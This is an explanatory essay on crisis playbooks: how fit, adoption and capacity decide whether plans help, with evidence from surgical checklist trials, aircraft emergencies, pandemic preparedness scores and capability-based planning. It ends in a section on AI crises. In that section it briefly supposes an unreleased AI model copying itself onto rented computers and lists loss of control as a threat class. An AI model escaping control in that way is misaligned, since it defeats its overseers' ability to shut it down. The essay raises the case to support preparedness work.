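# Playbooks for catastrophic technology crises: when plans made in advance help and when they go unused

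## What is a crisis playbook, and what has to go right for it to help?

A crisis playbook is a document, written before an emergency, that sets out what the people in charge should ask, whom they should consult, what they will have to decide and who does what. Health departments write playbooks for epidemics, and armed forces, finance ministries and reactor operators have similar documents under other names. Many of these cover events that somebody has lived through before. Planning is harder for catastrophes that are rare or have never happened, such as a pandemic from an unknown virus, a nuclear exchange, a collapse of the banking system, or a loss of control over an AI system, in which the system acts outside human direction and nobody can readily stop it.

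A plan for such an event can fail in two ways. The crisis may look nothing like the one the planners imagined, or officials may not use the plan even when the crisis is close to what it describes. Better foresight might fix the first problem but would not help with the second.

The National Security Council's *Playbook for early response to high-consequence emerging infectious disease threats* (2016) provides a useful working definition. It describes itself as a decision-making tool that lists questions to ask, agencies to consult on each, and decisions for senior officials. ASPR, the preparedness and response office of the US health department, also wrote playbooks, for hazards from anthrax to earthquakes. It wrote them at the health secretary's level to show where decisions would be needed, and told readers not to expect instructions for carrying out the work.

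### Neighbouring documents

A playbook is for people who have to choose what to do in a crisis, such as a power grid failure. Other planning documents serve different purposes. A *strategy* sets goals for years ahead, such as new transmission lines by 2035. A *risk register* lists a national blackout among other dangers, with rough estimates of how likely and how bad each one is, but it doesn't explain how to respond. A *standard operating procedure* gives a trained worker the fixed steps of one known task, such as reconnecting a substation. According to NWCG's *Standard Operating Procedures*, guidance from the body that coordinates US wildfire agencies, such a procedure usually has a number, a title, a statement of purpose, an effective date and a review date. A *checklist* is shorter and covers only the few things someone must not forget, such as a hospital engineer starting a generator.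 Like a procedure, it suits work where the right step is already known.

The document most similar to a crisis playbook is the emergency operations plan. Riverside Community College District's *Glossary of Terms* defines it as an all-hazards document that specifies who acts, when and where, based on assumptions set in advance. (All-hazards planning prepares the functions that most emergencies need, such as communication and command, whatever the threat.) The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) describes the usual structure as a base plan with annexes. Practitioners also confuse the different types of plan. According to HSToday's *Theoretical to Practical*, new emergency managers get little training in them, and the confusion has caused problems in the profession. Real documents do sometimes combine types. ASPR's playbooks,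 for example, included pre-drafted orders, which are closer to procedure than to strategy.

A crisis playbook differs from a bill that someone drafts early and keeps for the right moment. After a blackout, a parliament may pass a law on backup power that it refused the year before. A policy window is a short period like this, when a shock makes the politically impossible possible. *Ideas, crisis, policy, and administration* (2022) makes the general point that one person's crisis may be another's opportunity. Someone who writes a blackout playbook wants to restore power, while the bill's drafter wants to change the law and can succeed even if the response to the blackout goes badly.

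### What a playbook contains

Suppose the energy ministry of a mid-sized country writes a six-page plan for a grid failure. The plan begins with a *trigger*, an observable event or threshold that sets off the planned action. Here, the trigger is a report from the grid operator that a third of customers have lost power and that it cannot promise to restore service within six hours. Because the threshold was agreed in advance, nobody has to spend the first hour arguing about whether this is an emergency.

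The pages then divide the response into phases, such as the first hour, the first three days, and the slow return of supply. Each phase has a list of questions, with the name of the office that can answer each one. Does the operator know the cause? Could it be an attack? Which hospitals have less than a day of generator fuel? The pages next list the decisions that only someone senior can make, such as which districts get power first, whether to release diesel from the national reserve, and whether to close the schools. Roles come last. The minister, or her deputy if nobody can reach her, decides the order of restoration, the operator advises, and the army moves fuel. The pages also give a radio frequency, because the mobile network will run out of battery within hours.

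ASPR's playbooks had a similar five-part structure. They began with a scenario, which is a specific imagined course of events. The second part was a concept of operations, with phases from the first alert to the withdrawal of the teams. The last three parts were action steps, pre-drafted orders, and a list of the information decision-makers would need.

### Fit, adoption and capacity

Whether those six pages help depends on three conditions.

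*Fit* is how closely the actual crisis resembles the one the playbook was written for. Suppose the ministry planned for a winter storm that brings down lines in the north, but instead a software fault blacks out the whole country and two of its neighbours. The page on borrowing repair crews from across the border is now useless, but the page on hospital fuel is still as useful as before. One playbook can therefore fit a crisis in some parts and not in others.

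When the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas and Louisiana in 2003, emergency managers in those states had no plan for it. *Planning and Improvisation in Emergency Management*, by McEntire, Boudrot and colleagues, describes how they adapted the plans they had or worked out new methods for handling scattered debris, human remains and public information. McEntire and colleagues attribute the gap between plans and events partly to the limits of human foresight and partly to politicians who may shape a plan to play down a risk. Some planners try to get round the foresight problem through capability-based planning, in which they identify what responders must be able to do across many scenarios, without ranking the scenarios by likelihood.

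*Adoption* is whether the people with authority use the plan when the crisis comes. *The value of crisis plans* (2020), a case study of a water-pollution incident in Sweden, drew on interviews, notes and observation at a municipal council and two county bodies. The staff who dealt with the pollution relied on professional knowledge and earlier experience. They did not use the crisis plan, which was written neither by them nor for them. The study concludes that people who know the place and the task can improvise even in a new situation, and that a plan becomes valuable when the task itself is unknown.

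One incident is weak evidence, but it suggests that a plan hasn't necessarily failed just because nobody used it. A plan adds little when the crew already knows how to do the job. Catastrophes should be different, because hardly anyone in office has handled one before, so leaving a plan unused could be a large loss.

*Capacity* is the staff, equipment, money and legal powers needed to carry out the plan. McEntire and colleagues note that New Orleans had a very detailed plan before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, covering hurricane impacts, evacuation and shelter. The expected kind of disaster arrived, but the city could not carry out the plan. This was a failure of capacity rather than fit, because a better forecast of the hurricane would not have given the city the means it lacked. A crisis can also destroy capacity that existed the day before. On September 11, 2001, fire gutted New York's emergency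 operations centre in the World Trade Center complex, and officials ran the response from a police training facility and later from a pier on the Hudson. For such cases, Brown and Eriksson (2008), in *A plan for (certain) failure*, suggested ways to write plans that would still guide an organisation after part of it had stopped working.

Even a plan that meets all three conditions can be followed by a bad response. Eriksson and McConnell (2011), in *Contingency planning for crisis management*, argue that a crisis response can fail despite sound planning or succeed despite poor planning, because many things affect it and planners can anticipate only some of them. It therefore seems best to treat fit, adoption and capacity as what the document needs to make a difference. The success of the whole response also depends on other factors, including luck.

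### Eisenhower's remark

A well-known view holds that most of this misses the point, because the benefit comes from writing the plan and hardly at all from having it. President Dwight Eisenhower spoke on November 14, 1957, at a conference of the National Defense Executive Reserve, whose audience *Joint Force Quarterly 81* describes as industrialists. The Eisenhower Library gives his words as "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." He said he had heard the line long before in the Army. A later version, in which plans are "useless" and planning is "indispensable", comes from Richard Nixon's 1962 book *Six Crises*, according to the quotation collection WIST (2010).

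Before making the remark, Eisenhower told a story, transcribed in Necessary Facts' *The Next Hurricane Harvey* (2018). Before the United States entered the First World War, the Army's staff college at Leavenworth set its map exercises in Alsace-Lorraine and the Champagne. A group of young reformers thought this was silly and brought in maps of places where the American Army might fight, including Gettysburg and Leavenworth itself. About two years later, the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and the Champagne.

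By replacing an outlandish scenario with plausible ones, the reformers ended up with scenarios that matched events less well. Eisenhower concluded that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not go the way anyone planned. Shtar's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything* quotes the longer passage, in which Eisenhower went on to advise discarding all the plans when the emergency comes and starting again. But he added that people who have not been planning cannot start to work, "intelligently at least".

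Taken literally, the first half of the remark is too strong. An emergency can come at an unexpected time but be of a familiar kind, as hurricanes are in New Orleans, and then parts of the old plan will still apply. The second half deserves to be taken seriously, but it covers fewer people than it seems to. Eisenhower wanted his listeners to keep themselves "steeped in the character of the problem" that they might one day have to solve. People gain that knowledge by planning, so it helps only if those who did the planning are still in post when the crisis comes. The Swedish water staff, who had no hand in their plan, could not have gained it this way, and neither can a minister who took office last month and inherits a document from a consultant.

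Planning agencies make a similar case for the planning process. According to FEMA's *Comprehensive Guides*, it makes a community think through the whole course of a possible crisis, work out which capabilities it would need and settle roles. That is plausible, but a president's anecdote and an agency's account of its own work do not show how big the benefit is.

### A simple model

A short formula helps to show how these things interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers and estimates nothing.

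V = c·f·u·g − c·(1−f)·u·h − k

Here V is the net value of writing the plan, c is the chance that a relevant crisis comes while the plan is current, f is the chance that the plan fits the crisis, and u is the chance that officials use it. Using a plan that fits brings a gain of g compared with responding without it, while using one that does not fit does harm h. Writing and maintaining the plan costs the ministry k whatever happens.

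Suppose c = 0.2, f = 0.3, u = 0.25, g = 1000, h = 200 and k = 5, with g, h and k in any shared unit. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 1000 = 15, and the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.25 × 200 = 7. V is therefore 15 − 7 − 5 = 3, so the playbook is barely worth doing. The table varies fit and adoption and keeps the other values fixed.

| Fit (f) | Adoption (u) | Expected gain | Expected harm | Cost | V |
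|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.8 | 5 | −1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 30 | 14 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 21 |

With these numbers, the plan is worth making only if the chance of use is above about 16%. Doubling adoption raises V from 3 to 11, while doubling fit instead raises it to 21. Both changes double the expected gain, but doubling adoption also increases the expected harm, because officials who use a plan more often also follow it more often when it is wrong. Doubling fit reduces the expected harm because the plan is wrong less often.

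Rearranging the formula brings out something less obvious:

V = c·u·(f·g − (1−f)·h) − k

Adoption multiplies the value in the bracket, which can be negative. With g = 1000 and h = 200, it is negative when f is below one in six. Getting officials to follow the plan then makes matters worse, so the plan is better left unused.

In the model, use and fit are independent, which is probably unrealistic. Sensible officials might see that a plan does not fit the crisis and set it aside. If they always did so, the harm of 7 would disappear and V would be 10 in the first row. But there is some reason to doubt that officials are so selective. Svensson (2024), in *Crisis managers would benefit from a more flexible approach*, reports on research by Edward Deverell and Adrian Ganic into how crisis managers judge performance. The research produced eleven indicators, all on themes of rationalisation, control,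 and following routines and plans. Managers who measure themselves that way have a motive to stick to a plan after it has stopped making sense. McEntire and colleagues likewise cite research in which practitioners relied so heavily on plans that they lost initiative during the response.

The formula also leaves out capacity, and a lack of it can turn a positive V negative. Suppose the ministry has the fuel tankers and legal powers it needs only half the time, and that following a fitting plan without them achieves nothing. The expected gain then falls from 15 to 7.5 and, with the other terms unchanged, V falls from 3 to −4.5.

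The calculation also leaves out Eisenhower's point that officials learn by planning. They would carry that learning into the crisis whether or not anyone opened the document, so it would be an extra gain that depends on neither f nor u. Even if having done the planning were worth only 25 in a crisis, a fortieth of what a fitting plan gives, its expected value would be 0.2 × 25 = 5, enough to cover the whole cost of a plan that nobody used.

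A plan can also do harm in the same way, by giving false reassurance. McEntire and colleagues describe a "paper plan syndrome", in which officials produce a plan only to comply with a law or satisfy the public. Community leaders often respond to questions about readiness by saying they "have a plan", and seem to forget the other work that readiness takes. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls the most extreme cases fantasy documents, plans that reassure the public but could not work. If the energy minister can point to her six pages whenever someone asks about blackouts, she may put off buying the tankers. The country would then have fewer of them when the blackout came than if nobody had written a plan.

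## Do people handle emergencies better when they follow a written plan?

Nobody has measured the gains and chances in that model for a national catastrophe. The closest measurements come from hospitals, where researchers can stage the same emergency many times with and without a written plan.

### Trials in simulated emergencies

Cardiac arrests and massive bleeds are fairly common in the operating rooms of a large hospital, but any one doctor may go years without seeing one. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga, Bader and Wong, 2013) tested whether checklists help people who rarely face such crises. Seventeen operating-room teams from three hospitals took part in 106 simulated crises. Each team used checklists in a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest. The scenarios included severe allergic reactions and air bubbles in the bloodstream,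 according to AHRQ (2013), the US government agency that funded the trial. Teams were scored on steps such as calling for help within a minute of an abnormal heart rhythm.

Teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps when working from memory and 6% when using the checklists. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and scenarios, and for learning and fatigue, Arriaga and colleagues estimated that the risk of missing a step with the checklists was 0.28 times the risk without them (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). All 17 teams did better with the checklists.

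The effect is large, and the random split makes other explanations unlikely. But the trial counted steps on a simulated patient, so it did not measure lives saved. It also removed two of the ways a plan can fail. The checklists covered the crises that the researchers staged, so they fit almost perfectly, and the researchers supplied them on the spot, so adoption was much easier than on an ordinary working day. The result is therefore roughly the benefit of a plan that fits the crisis and that people use.

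Teams also did better with written aids in most other simulations. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* (Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues, 2023) summarises several. In one, emergency-department teams working their normal shifts carried out a median of 39% of the key actions from memory and 86% with checklists. The gain in a simulated intensive care unit was smaller, from seven key items to nine. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Impact of Two Different Cognitive Aid Bundle Designs*, 27 anaesthesia teams still missed a median of 27% or 29% of the critical steps with an aid, depending on which of two designs they used.

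Swedish primary care is an exception. For *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* (2021), Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues staged 100 emergencies with staff from 22 health centres, who used their own centre's equipment. In 45 of the runs, checklists hung on the walls and a copy lay on the emergency trolley. Access to the checklists made no difference to whether staff carried out the treatments. It shortened the time to only one of the ten treatments, giving sugar to a patient in a coma, from 756 seconds to 632. That result may be due to chance, since ten independent comparisons with no real effect would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one statistically significant difference at the usual threshold.

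The staff struggled mainly with the equipment. They misused the adrenaline injector in 28 of 37 attempts, sometimes by holding it upside down, and had trouble finding the sugar solution in nine runs. The plan fitted the emergency, but the centre lacked the capacity to carry it out, since a poster's instruction to give adrenaline is little help to someone who cannot work the injector.

### Use in real emergencies

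Outside a simulator, someone has to remember that the checklist exists and decide to pick it up. Hospitals usually bind their crisis checklists into an *emergency manual* and keep a copy in each operating room. Clebone, Klock and colleagues (2025) surveyed anaesthesia staff at the University of Chicago in 2016 and again in 2017 for *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?* Between the surveys, the department put laminated cards in the top drawer of every anaesthesia machine and gave lectures on why to use them.

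Staff reported using an aid in 12 of 180 emergencies before the campaign and 15 of 155 afterwards, which Clebone and colleagues do not count as an increase. The cards did improve access, since staff gave "not available" as their reason for not using an aid 17 times, down from 50. But the most common reason was that they didn't need one, usually because they already knew what to do, and they gave that reason almost as often after the campaign (57 times) as before (60).

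Those figures probably understate how often people use a checklist when one applies. Many of the reported emergencies were drops in blood pressure or oxygen, for which the department had written no checklist. The survey also relied on people's memory of events up to six months old.

Other hospitals report much more use. Stanford hung manuals in all its operating rooms in 2012 and trained staff to use them. *Emergency Manual Uses During Actual Critical Events and Changes in Safety Culture* (2016) reports that 45% of the trainee anaesthetists who answered a survey there (19 people) had used one in a real emergency within 15 months. This is a share of doctors, so someone who opened the manual in only one of five emergencies still counts as a user, whereas the Chicago figure is a share of emergencies. Interviews at two large hospitals with a history of such training allow a fairer comparison.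 Teams there used the manual with 37 of 69 patients in crisis, so a rate above half is possible.

There is little evidence on whether the manual helps real patients, and some of it comes from the same interviews. Dryver and colleagues report that using the manual led staff to find and correct an omission in 59% of cases. In 56% of the cases where staff had not used it, they later identified omissions or delays of their own. These are the staff's own judgements, and nobody assigned the manual at random, so teams may well have left it closed in the fastest and most chaotic cases.

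*Factors associated with the use of cognitive aids in operating room crises* (Alidina, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues, 2018) examined what increases the use of crisis checklists. It surveyed people who had downloaded the checklists from Stanford or from Ariadne Labs in Boston. Of 1,700 complete replies, 709 came from places that had downloaded the checklists but not put them to use. The main analysis covered 368 US facilities that had got further, and scored each on eight steps, such as adapting the checklist to the building, piloting it, training staff and monitoring use.

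| Steps completed | Facilities | Share reporting regular use in crises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 26% |
| 2 | 67 | 61% |
| 4 | 45 | 84% |
| 8 | 13 | 92% |

Regular use was also more common where leaders supported the checklists and gave staff time to train, and less common where nobody had taken on the job of promoting them. Only 14% of the people invited replied, and enthusiasts are more likely to reply to such a survey. A hospital whose staff were keen enough to finish eight steps might also have used the checklists after fewer steps. So the table shows which hospitals use their checklists, but it is only suggestive evidence of what would get other hospitals to use theirs.

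One remedy is to stop relying on the person in charge to remember the plan. Stanford Health Care's *Doing it right when it matters* reports that clinicians often forgot the manual even after using it had become acceptable, so the hospital trained the whole team to prompt its use. Dryver and colleagues cite a simulation in which teams performed every critical action only when one member was assigned to read the steps aloud.

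People who use a written plan don't always start with it. In Chicago, 30% of the uses came after staff had taken the first critical steps. Dryver and colleagues distinguish reading each step and then doing it from acting first and using the list to check for gaps. In their own study at a hospital in Lund, they encouraged the second approach, in which the team makes its plan and then a nurse asks which checklist to display.

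### Two aircraft

Pilots train with checklists throughout their careers, so adoption is rarely the difficulty in a cockpit. Fit can be.

On January 15, 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain turned on the engine ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail. He then asked the first officer for the checklist for the loss of both engines, according to FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. The three-part checklist assumed an aircraft at cruising height, with time to restart an engine, but flight 1549 had reached only about 3,060 feet at its highest. Both pilots saw that they were flying too slowly for the best chance of a restart and were too low to gain the speed by diving.

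NTSB (2010), the US transport accident investigator, found from the flight recorders that the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines. The engines had never stopped burning fuel, but they were damaged inside and the pilots could not have restored them. The aircraft was on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, so the attempt took roughly a sixth of the time the crew had.

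NTSB concluded that the crew was right to use the checklist, because it was the most applicable one in the handbook even though it did not fully apply. A version for low altitude would have given the crew a better chance of finishing it, so the investigators asked manufacturers to write one and airlines to adopt it. All 155 people on board survived. The reasons NTSB lists include the crew's decisions and teamwork, rescuers who were close by, and the luck that this aircraft carried rafts for long flights over water, though it was not required to.

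On November 4, 2010, the crew of Qantas flight 32 faced dozens of written procedures after an engine on their Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics, and the aircraft's monitoring system displayed a procedure for each fault it detected. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2013 report, the crew took about 50 minutes to work through the first set. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, two more than usual. They declined to follow some procedures that called for moving fuel between tanks, because they could not be sure that the fuel system was intact. The aircraft landed safely with 469 people on board.

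Each of those procedures was reasonable for a single fault. The engineers who wrote them had not planned for dozens of faults at once, and only the crew could judge which procedures still made sense. A government would face a similar problem in a national emergency that knocked out power, phones and hospitals at the same time, because each ministry would use its own plan.

### Countries in the pandemic

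In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. It gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100, based on its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, its health system, its compliance with international norms, and its political and other risks. The average score was about 40. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

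Covid-19 arrived within months, and both countries had high death tolls. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared scores with early results in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that the scores did not predict the results. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken, Chin and colleagues, 2020) found that higher scores predicted a higher reported burden of Covid-19.

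Two features of the data could produce that result even if preparation saves lives. High-scoring countries tend to be rich and therefore have older populations, and Covid-19 killed old people far more often. High-scoring countries also test more people and record deaths more completely, and the ability to detect disease counts toward a country's score. The invented figures below, in deaths per 100,000 people, show how much this can matter.

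| | Country A (score 75) | Country B (score 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 100 | 16 |
| Actual deaths, if B records one in five | 100 | 80 |
| Deaths if B's population were as old as A's, with three times the risk | 100 | 240 |

Country A's death rate is six times country B's at the start and less than half of country B's at the end, although neither country's response has changed.

In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) corrected the comparison by using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, and adjusting for age. With these corrections the relationship reversed, and higher scores went with lower mortality. Some of the team had helped produce the index, which is a reason for others to repeat the analysis, but critics of the index should want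 these corrections too.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) also allowed for age and under-reporting, across 177 countries, but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower in countries where people had more trust in government and in each other. The negative link in the early studies therefore looks like an artefact, but whether the true link is positive or close to zero depends on the measure of success.

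Neither answer would be strong evidence about playbooks. The index combines laboratories, hospital beds, laws and written plans into one number, and it mostly measures capacity. A country can also score high without using its plans, as when the UK government dropped its pandemic plan and the US government left its playbook unused. Wealth or public trust could raise a country's score and lower its deaths even if its plans had no effect. All these countries faced the same virus in the same two years, so the studies amount to a single test of whether the index can predict how countries fare in a pandemic.

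### Can good planning fail and bad planning succeed?

Eriksson and McConnell argue that advance planning is less closely tied to a good crisis response than officials commonly assume, because planners can foresee only some of what shapes a response. Officials tend to believe that they have the best chance of responding well if they anticipate the crisis and arrange staff, equipment, control rooms and decision rules beforehand. Eriksson and McConnell still value contingency planning, but they advise expecting less of planners and being slower to vilify them afterwards.

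Eriksson and McConnell are right that one failed response is weak evidence against the planners, because a plan can greatly improve the odds of success without guaranteeing it. The surgical trial is consistent with this. All 17 teams did better with checklists, but they still missed 6% of the steps, and teams without checklists still completed 77%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-planned response succeeds 60% of the time and a badly planned one 40%, and that half of all governments plan well. Good planning then raises the chance of success by half, yet if a response fails, there is still a 40% chance that the planning was good. One failure therefore doesn't show that planning has a weak effect. Only comparisons across many cases, like the hospital trials, can measure that effect.

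It is harder to say how far those trials apply to catastrophes. The operating-room checklists condense what medicine has learned from many earlier patients, so an anaesthetist can draw on that experience in a crisis she has never seen. No profession has comparable experience of a nuclear exchange or an engineered virus, so anyone writing a plan for one has to guess at many of the right steps. Arriaga and colleagues could count missed steps only because doctors largely agree on what the steps are.

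An operating team learns within moments that a heart has stopped, and calling for help has almost no downside. In the first weeks of an epidemic, officials may disagree about whether there is an emergency, and their options, such as closing schools, are expensive and unpopular. A small team in one room can also agree to follow a checklist more easily than a dozen ministries can.

People also need a plan more when an emergency is rare, because they have less experience of it. The Chicago staff mostly left their cards in the drawer because they knew what to do, as did the Swedish water staff in *The value of crisis plans*. A minister in her first pandemic needs a plan more than they do, but her plan is more likely to be wrong.

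Not knowing what the emergency will be should matter least for the parts of a plan that do not depend on the cause of the crisis. For example, a team can decide in advance who reads the list aloud, and a cabinet can decide who takes charge if the minister is ill.

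## How can anyone plan for a crisis that nobody can predict?

A sceptic can accept that checklists help surgeons and still doubt that a government should write a playbook for a catastrophe. The argument goes like this:

1. Planners need a scenario to write a playbook, because they cannot list the decisions without some idea of what is happening.
2. Any one scenario is very unlikely to occur as written.
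3. A playbook helps only if the crisis matches its scenario.
4. Therefore most playbooks will not help.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute. Suppose a pandemic scenario has ten important details, such as where the outbreak starts and whether people spread the disease before they feel ill. If each detail has an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is about 11% (0.8^10). An 80% chance for each detail is optimistic for a kind of crisis that has never happened.

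Premise 3 is much weaker, because a plan can partly fit a crisis. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of the benefit of the energy ministry's blackout plan comes from general matters, such as who makes decisions and how to reach them. These have a 90% chance of fitting whatever blackout comes. The other 40% comes from pages about a winter storm, which have a 10% chance of fitting. Average fit is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. With this fit, the earlier formula gives a V of about 20, compared with 3 when fit was 0.3.

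Planners have put most of their effort into premise 1. They have tried to write plans that depend less on any one scenario.

### Planning for what emergencies share

GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, uses the attack on the Pentagon on September 11, 2001 to illustrate the case for all-hazards planning. An expert told the auditors that managing the scene required routine responses to a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd. Fire and police departments could practise all five without imagining the attack.

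Officials at the Department of Homeland Security also told GAO that about 80% of the tasks they had identified for 15 very different disasters were common to all of them. This is strong evidence against the sceptic, but the figure counts every task equally, however important it is. In a pandemic, the 20% of tasks specific to disease include making a vaccine. All 15 disasters were also on US soil and mostly required the same police, fire and medical services, so the overlap could be much smaller for a banking collapse or a loss of control over an AI system.

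### Planning for abilities

Capability-based planners use scenarios, but not as forecasts. The method came from the armed forces. According to *Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning* (Caudle, 2005), the Pentagon had planned against specific threats since 1962. It prepared heavily for a few large wars and largely ignored other possibilities, and the official scenarios in effect became specifications that kept existing programmes going. From 2001 it planned instead for how an adversary might fight, whoever and wherever that adversary was.

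| Approach | Starting question | What planners produce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario-based | What will happen? | Steps for one course of events | Little use if something else happens |
| All-hazards | What does nearly every emergency need? | Command, communication and other shared functions | Leaves out tools for unusual threats |
| Capability-based | What must we be able to do across many scenarios? | A list of abilities to build, with priorities | Inherits the biases of the scenario set |

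*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) shows that officials can plan for a crisis with little forecasting. For instance, they can ask who would detect it today if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would be responsible, and whether anyone has the legal power to order a shutdown. They can find the gaps without estimating how likely the event is.

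### Decisions that hold up when the forecast is wrong

The usual alternative is "predict-then-act", in which planners rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those with the highest expected harm. This works well for house fires, where insurers have long records, but badly under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha describes two ways it fails: people who disagree about the forecast cannot agree on a plan, or planners trust the forecast and their plan doesn't work when events go differently.

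In robust decision making, analysts start with a candidate plan rather than a prediction. They test it against hundreds of plausible futures and revise it to handle those in which it does badly. They want a plan that does acceptably in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

Suppose the energy ministry can afford either more repair crews or diesel generators for hospitals. The invented scores below, out of 100, show how well each would protect people in three kinds of blackout.

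| | Storm | Cyberattack | Gas shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair crews | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Hospital generators | 60 | 60 | 50 |

If the ministry's experts put the chances at 70%, 20% and 10%, the crews have an expected score of 66 and the generators 59, so it should hire the crews. If the experts put them at 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected scores are 50 for the crews and 58 for the generators, so the generators are the better choice. The decision therefore depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. A robust planner can instead compare each option's worst regret, which is the most it could fall short of the better option. The crews could fall short by 50 points, in a cyberattack, and the generators by only 30, in a storm. The planner would therefore favour the generators, without having to estimate any probabilities.

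Ignoring probability can also lead to bad decisions. If storms cause 95% of blackouts, the generators are the wrong purchase, and a planner who knows that figure should use it. Robust planners still have to decide which futures count as plausible, and they cannot test a plan against a future nobody thought to include.

### Fifteen scenarios for the United States

The United States tried capability-based planning on a national scale after a December 2003 presidential directive called for an all-hazards preparedness goal. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios. By GAO's count, 12 were terrorist attacks, including a nuclear device, anthrax, a chlorine explosion and a cyberattack. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and pandemic influenza. The Council left out industrial accidents and floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because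 it thought that tested responses already existed or that one of the 15 scenarios covered them.

The Department of Homeland Security then listed more than 1,600 tasks that the scenarios would require, picked out about 300 as critical, and grouped those into 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue. Its *Target Capabilities List* (2007) has 37. States and cities could use the list to look for gaps in their own readiness.

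Local officials asked why terrorism took up so much of the set. The department replied that it had not ranked the scenarios by risk and meant them to cover the range of tasks responders might face. Its fact sheet, *Strengthening National Preparedness*, also says that the scenarios are neither exhaustive nor predictive. This defence is reasonable in principle, because twelve attack scenarios need not distort a list of abilities if they call for the same abilities as floods and fires.

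Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless cite the set as a case in which the choice of scenarios skewed the capabilities. The evidence supports a milder version of that claim. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to all hazards, including every one for response and recovery. The bias was in the capabilities meant for use before a disaster. All five prevention capabilities concerned terrorism, and so did the one for protecting critical infrastructure, although many of its tasks would also limit damage from storms or earthquakes. The list had no separate category for steps, such as building codes, that reduce the damage from natural disasters in advance. The system that replaced it has one, called "mitigation", which FEMA's *National Preparedness System as defined by PPD-8* includes among its five areas of work.

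Federal grants focused on terrorism even more than the list of scenarios did. In 2005, almost three of every four federal grant dollars for first responders went to programmes focused on terrorism. Of the 39 fire, police and other departments that answered GAO's question, 31 disagreed that federal training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards. But Congress and the president had told the Department of Homeland Security to emphasise terrorism, so the grants would probably have done so whatever the scenarios were. Fear of terrorism after September 11 may well explain the emphasis in both the grants and the scenarios.

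A fixed set of scenarios also becomes outdated. Caudle complained in 2005 that all 15 scenarios described events in the "here and now", so the abilities built for them might suit the following year but be obsolete in five. Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, notes that none of the scenarios involved a hostile state. A 2006 law, in the U.S. Code's *National planning scenarios*, allowed officials to write scenarios reflecting the relative risk of all hazards. A new national system replaced the original 15 in 2011.

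*Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities*, a guide for states making the switch, matches the old list to the new one. Cybersecurity and housing have no counterpart in the old list, partly because the guide matches each old capability to only one new one, even where it partly covers another. Still, the 15 scenarios had included both a cyberattack and a major hurricane, which would leave many people without homes. Including the right scenario did not ensure that planners identified the capabilities it required.

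### Triggers that need no forecast

A plan can also avoid relying on predictions by using a trigger, an event that puts the plan into effect. The trigger in the blackout plan works whether the power fails next week or in 2050, and whether ice or software causes the failure. Many AI companies have made similar if-then commitments to apply particular safeguards once a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

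With a trigger, planners don't need to know when a crisis will happen, but they still have to know what to watch for. The measure they choose may not capture the crisis, such as a blackout that affects only a tenth of customers but cuts power to every hospital in the capital. They also have to set the threshold high enough to avoid false alarms, which make people stop believing it, but low enough that people act before harm builds up.

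People may also disagree about where the threshold lies. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change, in which a group must together invest enough to avoid a catastrophic threshold. When players were uncertain where the threshold was or what crossing it would do, joint investment collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file their triggers, intended actions and resources before a crisis. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their triggers were met. The risk of losing money could help with adoption as well as coordination.

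Robust planners use similar observable signs, called signposts, to decide when to revise a plan. The US scenarios might have stayed relevant longer if officials had been required to review the list after an event such as the first cyberattack to shut down a large hospital system.

### Matching abilities to AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues try to combine these ideas for AI. They start with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class they choose three yes-or-no questions, or axes, and look for a scenario that matches each combination of answers.

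| Threat class | The three axes |
|---|---|
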